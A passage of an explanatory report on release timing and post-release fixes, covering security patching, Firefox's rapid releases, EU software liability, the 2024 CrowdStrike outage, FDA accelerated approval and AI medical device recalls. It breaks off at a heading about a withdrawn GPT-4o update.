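A larger pre-release trial can also make the release earlier or later. A vendor whose software has few bugs and whose bug reports are cheap to handle tends to extend the trial, because it gains more from each week of testing. A vendor with high report-handling costs tends to end the trial sooner.

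Crash reports cover only failures that a person or a program detects. August and Niculescu point out that an intruder can use a security flaw for months without causing a crash.

### How fast and how well vendors repair security flaws

Li and Paxson (2018), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 repairs to over 3,000 security flaws in 682 open-source programs. They estimated each flaw's minimum age from the last time anyone had changed the faulty lines before the repair. Half of the flaws had been in the code for at least 438 days before a developer repaired them, and a third for more than three years. A vendor that delayed release by a few months would probably still have missed most flaws of this kind.

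A researcher who finds a flaw often reports it privately to the vendor or to a coordinating body such as CERT/CC, which gives the vendor time to prepare a patch before publishing the details. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) argues that vendors typically take longer to release a patch than is best for society. A publication deadline makes them work faster, because attackers can use the published details against their customers. The coordinating body should therefore give vendors less time, but publishing before a patch is ready exposes those customers to attack.

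This model leaves open how strongly real vendors respond. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws shared by several vendors and found that a vendor's patching time depended both on competitors with the same flaw and on affected vendors in other markets. Competition for customers does not easily explain the influence of vendors in other markets. Disclosure may explain it, since one vendor's patch can reveal the flaw in the other vendors' products.

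Li and Paxson found that 79% of flaws had been fixed by the time they became public. Of the remaining 21%, about a quarter were still unfixed 30 days later. The true proportion left unfixed is probably higher, because the sample includes only flaws with a known fix and so excludes any that developers never fixed. It also covers only open-source projects, and commercial vendors may fix flaws faster or more slowly.

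Patches can be defective too. Li and Paxson examined 50 of the security flaws that had needed several code changes, and estimated that about 7% of all security patches were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors. Developers typically took about six months to follow up an incomplete patch and about a month to follow up one that had introduced an error. Both percentages are probably too low, because the method could find only follow-up patches that referred to the original, and there had been little time for faults in the newest patches to be discovered.

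### An issued patch is not an installed patch

Customers remain exposed until they install the patch. If a vendor takes four weeks to issue a patch and customers take another ten weeks on average to install it, the average exposure is 14 weeks. Halving the vendor's time would reduce that to 12 weeks, and halving the customers' time would reduce it to nine.

A patch can increase the risk to users who don't install it, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. In open-source projects, attackers may not have to wait for the patch to be released. Li and Paxson found that more than half of the flaws they studied had a repair in the public code over two weeks before the official announcement, when few users would have received it.

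Customers may delay installing a patch because it takes time and can break something, and because part of the benefit goes to other people, whose computers are safer when fewer machines are open to attack. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* models a vendor that charges customers for the right to choose whether to patch and updates everyone else's copies automatically. In the model, this greatly reduces the number of unpatched machines and raises the vendor's profit. But it can leave society worse off if automatic patching was already cheap, because the vendor's prices lead some people to stop using the program.

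*The Attack of the Clones* tracked how updates to ten applications spread across real computers. It warns that the program a computer uses by default to open a type of file can remain vulnerable even after the program's vendor has introduced automatic updates.

In the earlier worked example, releasing immediately made sense only if the seller could stop more than about 76% of later use. By that standard, a perfect patch that half the customers never install would not justify early release, even though the vendor could truthfully say it had fixed the bug.

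### Firefox's move to six-week releases

Frequent releases should get finished repairs to customers sooner, but they leave less time to test each version. In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version of Firefox every six weeks, which allows a natural comparison with its earlier schedule. Mozilla argued at the time that small, frequent releases would bring improvements to users faster and raise quality.

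Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, compared versions from before and after the change to rapid releases. Users did not experience significantly more bugs after release, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the program crashed sooner after users started it. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013) adds that developers fixed a smaller proportion of the reported bugs, and that another study had found that bugs were fixed more slowly under rapid releases. A team can fix bugs quickly and still leave more of them unfixed if it concentrates on the easy or urgent ones.

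Repairing a bug faster may also not get the repair to users any sooner. In *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) studied how long finished repairs waited before Mozilla included them in a release. They concluded that rapid releases may not deliver repairs faster. Developers prioritized repairs finished in the current cycle under the six-week schedule, whereas they prioritized the backlog under the older, slower one.

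Mozilla can also move an urgent repair ahead of the normal schedule, so the repair skips some of the usual testing on trial versions. *Is it Safe to Uplift this Patch?* (2017) examined these repairs because they can introduce new faults.

The evidence from Firefox gives no clear reason to think that shorter testing periods made the browser much worse, at least when each version contained fewer changes. But it comes from one project, which has many users who report crashes and an established way of sending out updates. A vendor without these would be less likely to catch bugs that shorter testing missed.

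### Who pays for the bugs

Software licences usually leave the customer with most of the loss from bugs. They commonly provide the program "as is", exclude liability for lost profits or data, and limit compensation to roughly the price paid. August and Niculescu cite a 2002 estimate that faulty software cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year. The vendor pays for patches and loses some future sales, but it may lose much less than its customers do.

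Making vendors liable would raise what it costs them to release faulty software, but liability does not always work better than patching. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* models a monopolist and finds that the effect of liability depends on how much losses differ between customers. Patching can improve security and benefit society whether or not losses differ, if patches are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop.

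The European Union is about to make vendors liable for some of these losses. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that the vendor runs for its customers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain. Vendors cannot use a licence to exclude this liability.

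Under the Directive, individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property used only for work or data used professionally. Companies cannot claim, and neither can someone who has lost only money or working time. Users therefore still bear most of the losses caused by bugs in an ordinary office program. If the vendor in the release-date example had to cover a tenth of the customers' loss of 3 per fault, its cost per late fault would rise from 2 to 2.3, and its best release date would move from week 18 to week 24, still far short of week 46. The change should be larger for software in cars or medical equipment, where a fault can injure someone.

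Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went into circulation. The new Directive restricts this defence while the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to send it updates. During that time, the manufacturer is liable for defects caused by an update or by its failure to supply one needed for safety. It is not liable for a defect that remains because the owner did not install an update it supplied. The Directive does not itself require manufacturers to provide updates, and the release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

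Manufacturers have a separate defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the general state of scientific and technical knowledge. A vendor cannot rely on its own failure to look. The defence probably would not cover most programming errors, because existing methods could have found them. The test continues to apply after release while the manufacturer retains control of the product, so a vendor that can still issue updates has reason to keep watching for signs of failure. A defect that was undiscoverable at release may become discoverable later. Member states can withhold the defence under certain conditions.

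Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but the limit is 25 years if the injury appeared too slowly for the victim to sue in time.

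## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A vendor can avoid the long wait for customers to install a patch by installing it for them. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, routinely did this with the detection rules for Falcon, its security program for business computers. On 19 July 2024, one of these automatic updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike sent the updates out quickly to protect customers against attackers, so no customer had tried the file before the others received it.

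### How one file crashed Windows

Falcon's software on each computer, called the sensor, looks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code in occasional releases and sends new detection rules separately, in small "channel files". CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes these files as configuration data rather than code. Channel File 291 held rules for spotting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. CrowdStrike intended the new version to gather information on possible new techniques for such attacks.

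According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for these rules listed 21 pieces of information to compare with a pattern, but the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm while every rule accepted any value in the 21st position. One of the two rules added on 19 July required a specific pattern there, so the sensor looked for a 21st value and read past the end of the list in memory. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an invalid read stops the whole computer instead of a single program.

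The mismatch had been in the sensor since version 7.11, which CrowdStrike released on 28 February. All 12 automated test cases and a stress test on 5 March used a wildcard in the 21st position, which matched any value. CrowdStrike then sent customers four rules with the same wildcard in March and April without trouble. In July, an automatic checker approved the new file because it was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values.

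The four earlier updates ran without trouble on so many computers, but none of them used the 21st value, so more computers or more months with the same rules would not have exposed the fault. Running the new file on a single Windows computer very probably would have exposed it. CrowdStrike tested each new type of rule before its first use, but for later rules of the same type it relied on the checker and on the earlier successes.

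### The case for speed

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor code in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also keep some of their computers one or two versions behind. Channel files skipped these stages, so customers that ran an older sensor as a precaution still received the July file. Their computers could crash if the sensor was version 7.11 or later.

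The difference arose because attackers change their methods quickly, and computers without the latest rules may miss a new attack. Suppose one update in 5,000 crashes customers' computers and does $1 billion of damage if it reaches all of them. The expected damage is $200,000 per update. If staging delays each update by four hours and prevents nearly all of that damage, staging is worthwhile unless the delay lets through attacks that cost more than $50,000 an hour.

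A rule that blocks an attack already spreading among customers could be worth far more than that. The 19 July rules were meant to gather information, and CrowdStrike did not report any particular attack that made them urgent, so a few hours' delay would probably have done little harm. The need for speed is therefore a reason to have a fast route for emergencies, but a weak reason to use it for every file.

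### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 for each minute the file was available. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

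The withdrawal protected computers that had been offline during those 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* states that computers running macOS or Linux did not use the file. But Windows computers that had received the file had saved it to disk. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, to catch malware that runs before ordinary programs, so these computers read the bad file and crashed again, usually before they could download the corrected one. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes machines stuck in reboot loops.

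To break the loop, someone had to start the computer in a recovery mode and delete the file. Staff had to do this by hand on each machine unless their administrators could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Microsoft published repair scripts and assigned hundreds of engineers to help.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages cover all Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed. If the update had crashed a third of the computers, 97% online would mean about one in eleven of those was still down after five days.

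CrowdStrike could quickly stop distributing the update, but it could not recall the copies it had already sent or undo the disruption. AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta Air Lines cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, and that Delta put its losses at over $500 million. United Airlines cancelled about 1,500 flights. Most other airlines restarted their systems within hours, so the damage also depended on how well each CrowdStrike customer could recover.

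### What a first stage can reveal

A staged release provides more information when the first group is larger and failures appear sooner. With $p$ and $F(t)$ defined as in the loan example, a first stage of $n$ machines has an average of $n \times p \times F(t)$ failures by time $t$. The table gives this average for a fault that eventually affects one machine in 1,000, both when every failure appears on the first day and when failures are spread evenly over 30 days.

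| Machines in the first stage | Average failures on day one, if all are immediate | Chance of at least one | Average failures on day one, if spread over 30 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.3 | 28% |
| 85,000 | 85 | Nearly 100% | 2.8 | 94% |

Even the 94% in the last row is too high if computers also crash for other reasons. Suppose 85,000 machines normally produce 40 crashes a day. Chance alone would often change that number by ten or more, so an engineer would notice 85 extra crashes but not three. The company would have to wait longer into the 30 days or compare the group with similar machines that had not received the update.

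The July fault was far easier to find, because it crashed computers soon after they loaded the file. Testing the file on a hundred varied Windows machines would have been more than enough to reveal it. Even if CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 85,000 of the computers that eventually crashed, then waited two hours before sending it to more, it would have limited the damage to 1% of what occurred.

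Releasing an update in increasingly large stages can reveal rarer faults without exposing many machines to common ones. Suppose a vendor releases an update to 100 machines, then 1,000 more, then 10,000 more, and stops at the end of any stage in which a machine fails. If the update has an immediate fault that hits one machine in 1,000, about four machines would fail on average before the vendor stopped. Sending the same update to 8.5 million machines at once would crash about 8,500. The calculation assumes that a single failure is unmistakable and that the early machines resemble the later ones. A first stage of the vendor's own office computers could miss a conflict with software that only hospitals use.

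Staging works best against faults that appear quickly, leave a clear signal and affect the kinds of machine in the early groups. Sensor 7.11 went through CrowdStrike's normal staged process in February, but staging did not catch the mismatch in it because no rule yet used the 21st value. A count of crashes would also not expose a rule that failed to detect an attack. Arnold, Boston and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle*, note that deployed AI models often lack the clear measure of quality that an automatic rollback needs. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, points out that a system can also pass every stage and deteriorate later because its input data have changed.

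### Monitoring a rollout continuously

During a staged release, engineers want to stop a bad version as soon as possible without reacting to every chance fluctuation. Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the data. If an engineer uses a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and looks ten times at even intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. Looking only once, at the planned end of the test, avoids this but may leave users with a faulty version until then.

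*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a method used at Netflix to check new software versions continuously. A randomly chosen group of users receives the new version while a control group keeps the old one. For each group, the method plots the share of measurements at or below every possible value, such as the share of videos that start within two seconds. It draws a band around each curve and raises an alarm when the two bands separate at any point. Comparing whole curves can reveal that a new version makes the longest delays worse even when the average delay is unchanged.

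After $n$ measurements, each band extends above and below its curve by

$$\varepsilon_n = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln \ln(en) + 0.8\,\ln(1612/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the group's half of the permitted chance of a false alarm. Howard and Ramdas derived this formula so that the bands would be valid at every moment, not only at one chosen in advance. If the new version is no worse than the old one, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is therefore at most the chosen level, even if engineers check after every measurement.

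Continuous checking requires more data than a single test. With a 1% limit on false alarms and 10,000 measurements in each group, the bands extend 3.0 percentage points either way, compared with 1.7 points for a similar test used once. Matching the single test's precision would take about three times as many measurements.

If no alarm occurs, the test can stop once it has ruled out, with the chosen confidence, any difference larger than the developers will tolerate. The test can still miss smaller faults. A fault that affects one measurement in 1,000 moves the curve by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the bands would separate only after about 38 million measurements in each group.

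Lindon and colleagues compare the time between successive crashes or other events, which makes a large relative increase in the rate of a rare event much easier to detect. If errors arrive at random, the formula would confirm a doubling of the error rate after roughly 400 errors in the control group and 800 in the group with the new version.

In one Netflix rollout, the method took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the method detected it in 11 seconds from a drop in the number of successful starts. Lindon and colleagues say the previous approach would have taken 30 minutes or longer. Counting successes is also useful for faults like CrowdStrike's, since a computer that cannot start may be unable to report its own crash.

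Both examples come from Netflix's own engineers and involve problems that affected viewers immediately. The method is slower for rarely used devices, which produce little data, and its assumption that events follow a stable pattern may not hold in long tests. It cannot detect a failure that has not yet occurred, so it would not have shortened the wait for mortgage defaults.

### What CrowdStrike changed

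CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It planned to release these fixes for all affected Windows versions of the sensor by 9 August 2024. It also began checking the number of inputs whenever it builds a new sensor, and testing every field with something other than a wildcard. CrowdStrike now tests each new rule individually before release, even if an earlier rule of the same type passed.

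Under the new procedure, CrowdStrike sends rules first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. It collects data at each stage before continuing and can return to the previous version if it finds a problem. The input check deals with the July fault, and staging gives some protection against faults nobody thought to check for. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review its code and began an independent review of its testing and release process.

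Since August 2024, customers have also been able to choose when and where new rules reach their computers. A hospital could install them on its office computers first and on its emergency department's computers later. The computers that wait are less likely to crash but may fail to detect a new attack in the meantime. Waiting also helps only if other customers' computers, or others in the same organization, receive the rules earlier. If every customer chose the same 24-hour delay for all their computers, they would all receive the rules together a day later, with no more evidence from customers' computers than before.

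### The claims in late 2026

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, alleging computer trespass among other things, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. CrowdStrike has sued Delta in return. Both cases were pending in June 2026, when AJC reported that the US Department of Transportation had closed its investigation into Delta's treatment of passengers. The department found that Delta had given prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage. Its decision did not settle whether Delta or CrowdStrike was responsible for the airline's slow recovery.

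Passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. In June 2025, CrowdStrike announced that a federal court in Texas had dismissed a proposed class action because the Airline Deregulation Act bars state-law claims related to airline services. In September 2026, a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that appeals courts disagree about how far the Act reaches (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). If the dismissal stands, many of the people stranded by the outage will have no claim against CrowdStrike, even if Delta recovers damages.

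United's insurer, Homesite, wants a federal court to rule that it owes the airline nothing for its lost business, Romero (2026) reports in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*. Homesite argues that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Shareholders have also sued CrowdStrike's officers and directors on the company's behalf, but in 2025 the courts put those cases on hold until a separate investor class action is resolved.

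The outage does not seem to have done lasting damage to CrowdStrike's sales. CrowdStrike (2026) reported a record $333 million in net new annual recurring revenue for the quarter that ended in July, though its accounts still list costs from the incident separately. Customers may have stayed because they were satisfied with the repairs or because changing security software is difficult. Either way, CrowdStrike lost less future business than the scale of the outage might suggest, so how heavily it is penalized depends more on the courts.

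## Drugs and AI medical devices approved on early evidence in the United States

A US drug maker needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to release a drug. The FDA normally wants trials showing that patients live longer, feel better or function better. Such trials can take years for serious diseases, so since 1992 the FDA has also granted *accelerated approval*, which lets the maker sell a drug based on its effect on a *short-run proxy*. This is a quicker measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. After approval the maker must run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

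Patients and their doctors cannot tell when a drug has no effect, because some patients would have recovered without it and others would have got worse. The FDA may therefore learn little from years of sales that it didn't know at approval. The missing evidence on whether the drug works comes mainly from the confirmatory trial.

### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because it appeared to reduce early births, but required a trial to verify the benefit. In the study behind the approval, about 37% of treated women gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo.

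The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled its first patients in 2009, before the approval, but did not finish until 2018. American doctors already prescribed the hormone, which pharmacies had long mixed to order, and few women wanted to join a trial that gave them a one-in-three chance of a placebo. The organisers had to recruit most of the 1,708 participants abroad, largely in Russia and Ukraine.

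PROLONG found no benefit from the drug. About 11% of women in both groups gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies of treated women were no healthier. Births before 37 weeks, the proxy used for the approval, were about as common with the drug (23%) as with the placebo (22%). Because the drug's earlier effect on the proxy did not reappear, the trial did not show that the proxy was misleading. The company argued that the women in PROLONG were at lower risk than typical American patients, and the low rate of early births in the placebo group supports this. FDA staff replied that the drug had not helped the higher-risk women in the trial either.

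| Step | Dates | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to end of trial | February 2011 to October 2018 | Finding women who would accept a possible placebo |
| End of trial to proposed withdrawal | October 2018 to October 2020 | Analysing the results, consulting outside advisers and reviewing the case |
| Proposal to hearing | October 2020 to October 2022 | Preparing the formal hearing that the company requested |
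| Hearing to withdrawal | October 2022 to April 2023 | Reviewing the evidence and writing the decision |

About four and a half of the twelve years came after the trial had ended. Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA Officially Withdraws Makena* notes that an advisory committee recommended withdrawal in October 2022, and the drug stayed on sale for almost six more months. Makena's first seller had charged $1,500 an injection for a hormone that pharmacies had been mixing for $10 to $20. The drug's owner had good reason to request a hearing even if it expected to lose, because it could keep selling the drug in the meantime.

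The withdrawal also covered eight applications for generic versions, according to the FDA's notice (2023). American Regent, a generic maker, wrote in its *Product Information Bulletin* (2023) that it had stopped distribution immediately, but that doctors' offices and pharmacies might still hold some of its product. The FDA acknowledged that some of them might use up their remaining stock. The withdrawal could not undo the months of weekly injections that women had already received.

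### What happened to the cancer approvals

Cancer drugs have had a better record than Makena. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 cancer indications (uses of a drug for a particular disease) that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61%) to full approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still undecided. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal a median of 3.8 years, though a quarter of the withdrawals took more than 7.5 years.

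Among the 133 indications with a final result, 23% were withdrawn. The withdrawn share of all 167 will end up between 19%, if every undecided indication succeeds, and 39%, if they all fail. The undecided ones are probably weaker than average. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined the 102 indications that converted to full approval and found that drugs with a high clinical benefit tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest. It advises patients and oncologists to treat a delay as a warning.

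Some confirmatory trials are overdue. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* looked at US approvals based on trials with no comparison group. Of 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed their trial deadlines. The 23 withdrawals among these approvals took an average of five years, and the slowest took ten.

Full approval does not always mean that a drug prolongs life. Among 90 cancer indications in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, the FDA had verified the benefit of 51, but only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival, so at least 24 of the verified indications lacked it. A drug can pass its confirmatory trial by improving another proxy. Drugs without evidence of longer survival may still delay tumour growth or relieve symptoms, which patients also value.

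### The patients' case for early access

Patient groups, led by people with AIDS who expected to die before ordinary trials finished, pushed for accelerated approval to be created. A regulator that waits for more data can still approve a drug later, but a dying patient may not live long enough to choose whether to take it. If half of the people with a particular cancer die each year, only about 12% of today's patients will still be alive in 3.1 years, the median time to full approval.

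A drug can be worth taking in that situation even if it might not work. Suppose it adds four months of life on average if it works, and its side effects take away one month if it doesn't. The FDA converted 77% of settled cancer indications. If the drug has that chance of working, a patient who takes it gains almost three months on average. Taking it adds to the patient's life on average as long as the chance is above 20%.

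The argument is weaker when a proven treatment exists. If an older drug reliably adds three months and a patient can take only one of the two, the older drug is slightly better. Accelerated approval is therefore meant for drugs that offer an advantage over available treatments.

Early access to a drug can also delay the evidence that later patients need. Once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients have less reason to join a trial that may give them something else, as happened with Makena. If the trial then takes five years longer, patients during those years have to choose without its results. Recruiting participants before approval would reduce this problem, but people who are ill now would wait somewhat longer for the drug.

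### Starting the trial before the sale

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which gave the FDA explicit authority to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* reports that the agency had already begun to require this of some companies.

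The FDA said in December 2024 that it generally intended to enforce the requirement that a confirmatory trial be underway, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance* (2025). Under a non-binding draft of January 2025, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, the company must have begun enrolling patients, have a realistic completion date, and be making enough progress to meet it. The company proposes benchmarks for that progress before it applies for approval, as Fierce Pharma's *FDA looks to clarify confirmatory trial mandate for accelerated approvals* explains. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval* adds that the FDA may sometimes want enrolment to be complete, but may make exceptions for some rare diseases, where patients are hard to find.

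Makena would have met a requirement that only the start of the trial come before approval, because PROLONG began more than a year earlier. Recruitment became difficult after the approval. Requiring full enrolment before approval would have avoided that problem, but if recruitment had still taken several years, women would have waited that long for a drug that then looked effective.

The 2022 Act also shortened the withdrawal process. A company can now file a written appeal and meet senior officials, but it no longer gets the kind of formal hearing that took two years to arrange for Makena. The Act requires companies to report progress on confirmatory trials every six months, so the FDA should learn sooner when recruitment stalls.

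### How late safety problems appear

Side effects can go unnoticed for years even when a drug works. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one of these events. Only three events were withdrawals, so in most cases the FDA kept the drug on sale and told doctors more about its risks.

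The median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, and a quarter of the affected drugs had their first event within 2.5 years. So 2.5 years after approval, only about 8% of all the drugs had had a safety event, a quarter of the eventual number. The FDA may have learned of some risks well before it acted on them, so part of this lag may be time it spent deciding.

After adjusting for other characteristics, Downing and colleagues found that drugs given accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of safety events of other drugs. Accelerated approvals rest on less evidence, but the drugs also treat serious diseases, and treatments for those often have severe side effects. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, with the first action at a median of 2.2 years after approval.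 That 69% is not comparable with Downing and colleagues' 32%, because it also counts ordinary additions to a drug's list of warnings.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the FDA has aimed to decide on most applications within a fixed time. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined whether this pressure led to worse decisions. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They found that 14% of the near-deadline group later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest.

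The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. One of its officials also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the drugs in the comparison group may be unusual in other ways. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

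Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Five more problem drugs in the comparison group would raise its rate from 5% to 7%, so small errors in the records could change the gap substantially, though they would not remove it.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same association over a longer period. They suggested that officials short of time rush the last stage of a review, when they settle label warnings and risk management plans. They also accepted that deadlines could do more good than harm overall by getting useful drugs to patients sooner. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both, the association was no longer robust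 or statistically significant.

Difficult applications could explain the pattern even if reviewers did not rush. Reviewers take longer on them and so finish close to the deadline, and the same difficulties may cause safety problems later. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this objection by looking at dates unrelated to any particular application. They find that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. However, regulators may still choose which applications to finish before a holiday.

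Downing and colleagues also found 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved near the deadline. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, perhaps because their applications were straightforward. These results make it fairly likely that rushing to finish a review does some harm, but they give no reason to think that every fast review is careless.

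### Recalls of AI medical devices

Many medical devices now use AI, for example to find tumours in scans. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how most of these devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but usually does not have to test it on patients first. The older device may itself have reached the market with little clinical evidence.

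Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, and 79 of those recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of all the devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. About two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years were therefore first recalled within a year, a much shorter lag than for drugs.

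The most common causes of recalls were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner, and call for more research.

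Other differences between the companies could also explain these numbers. Listed companies may sell more copies of each device, which gives more users a chance to notice a fault, and they may report faults more thoroughly. They may also sell more hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 12% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware or the number of copies sold.

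The link between missing validation and recalls also looks weaker in Ren and colleagues' study of 903 devices. Before adjustment, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, a typical device's estimated risk of recall in its first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the difference. Only 43 devices had a recall. Even a strong association would not show that a trial would have prevented the recalls, because makers that run trials may also design and test their products more carefully.

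In Ren and colleagues' study, the most frequently reported problem with recalled devices was that people did not operate them as their makers expected. A test on stored scans would probably miss such problems, because no doctor uses the device during the test.

### Repairing and updating cleared software

Under US device law, a maker carries out a recall when it sends hospitals a patch for a dangerous fault or a letter telling them to avoid a certain setting, even though the hospitals return nothing. Recalled software often stays in use. Of the 182 recalls in Lee and colleagues' study, 108 were still open when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. A recall stays open until the FDA closes the case, so the maker may already have repaired some copies.

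Recall counts can also omit faults that a maker repairs in a routine update without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues could not include these updates. A company that labels such repairs as recalls may therefore look worse than one that calls them improvements.

An AI maker that wants to retrain its algorithm on new data would ordinarily need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The 2022 Act lets the maker instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may still need one.

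This lets hospitals receive improvements sooner, but makes the tests in the plan very important. Suppose a plan allows the release of any retrained version that finds at least 92% of the tumours in 200 scans with one tumour each. A version that would find only 90% in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of passing by luck. A larger test set would reduce that chance, but it would not help if the scans came from one hospital and the algorithm did worse on another hospital's machines. The maker therefore also needs to monitor each version after release. If monitoring reveals a fault, a hospital can return to the earlier version within a day, but the newer one may already have missed tumours in some patients.

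## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

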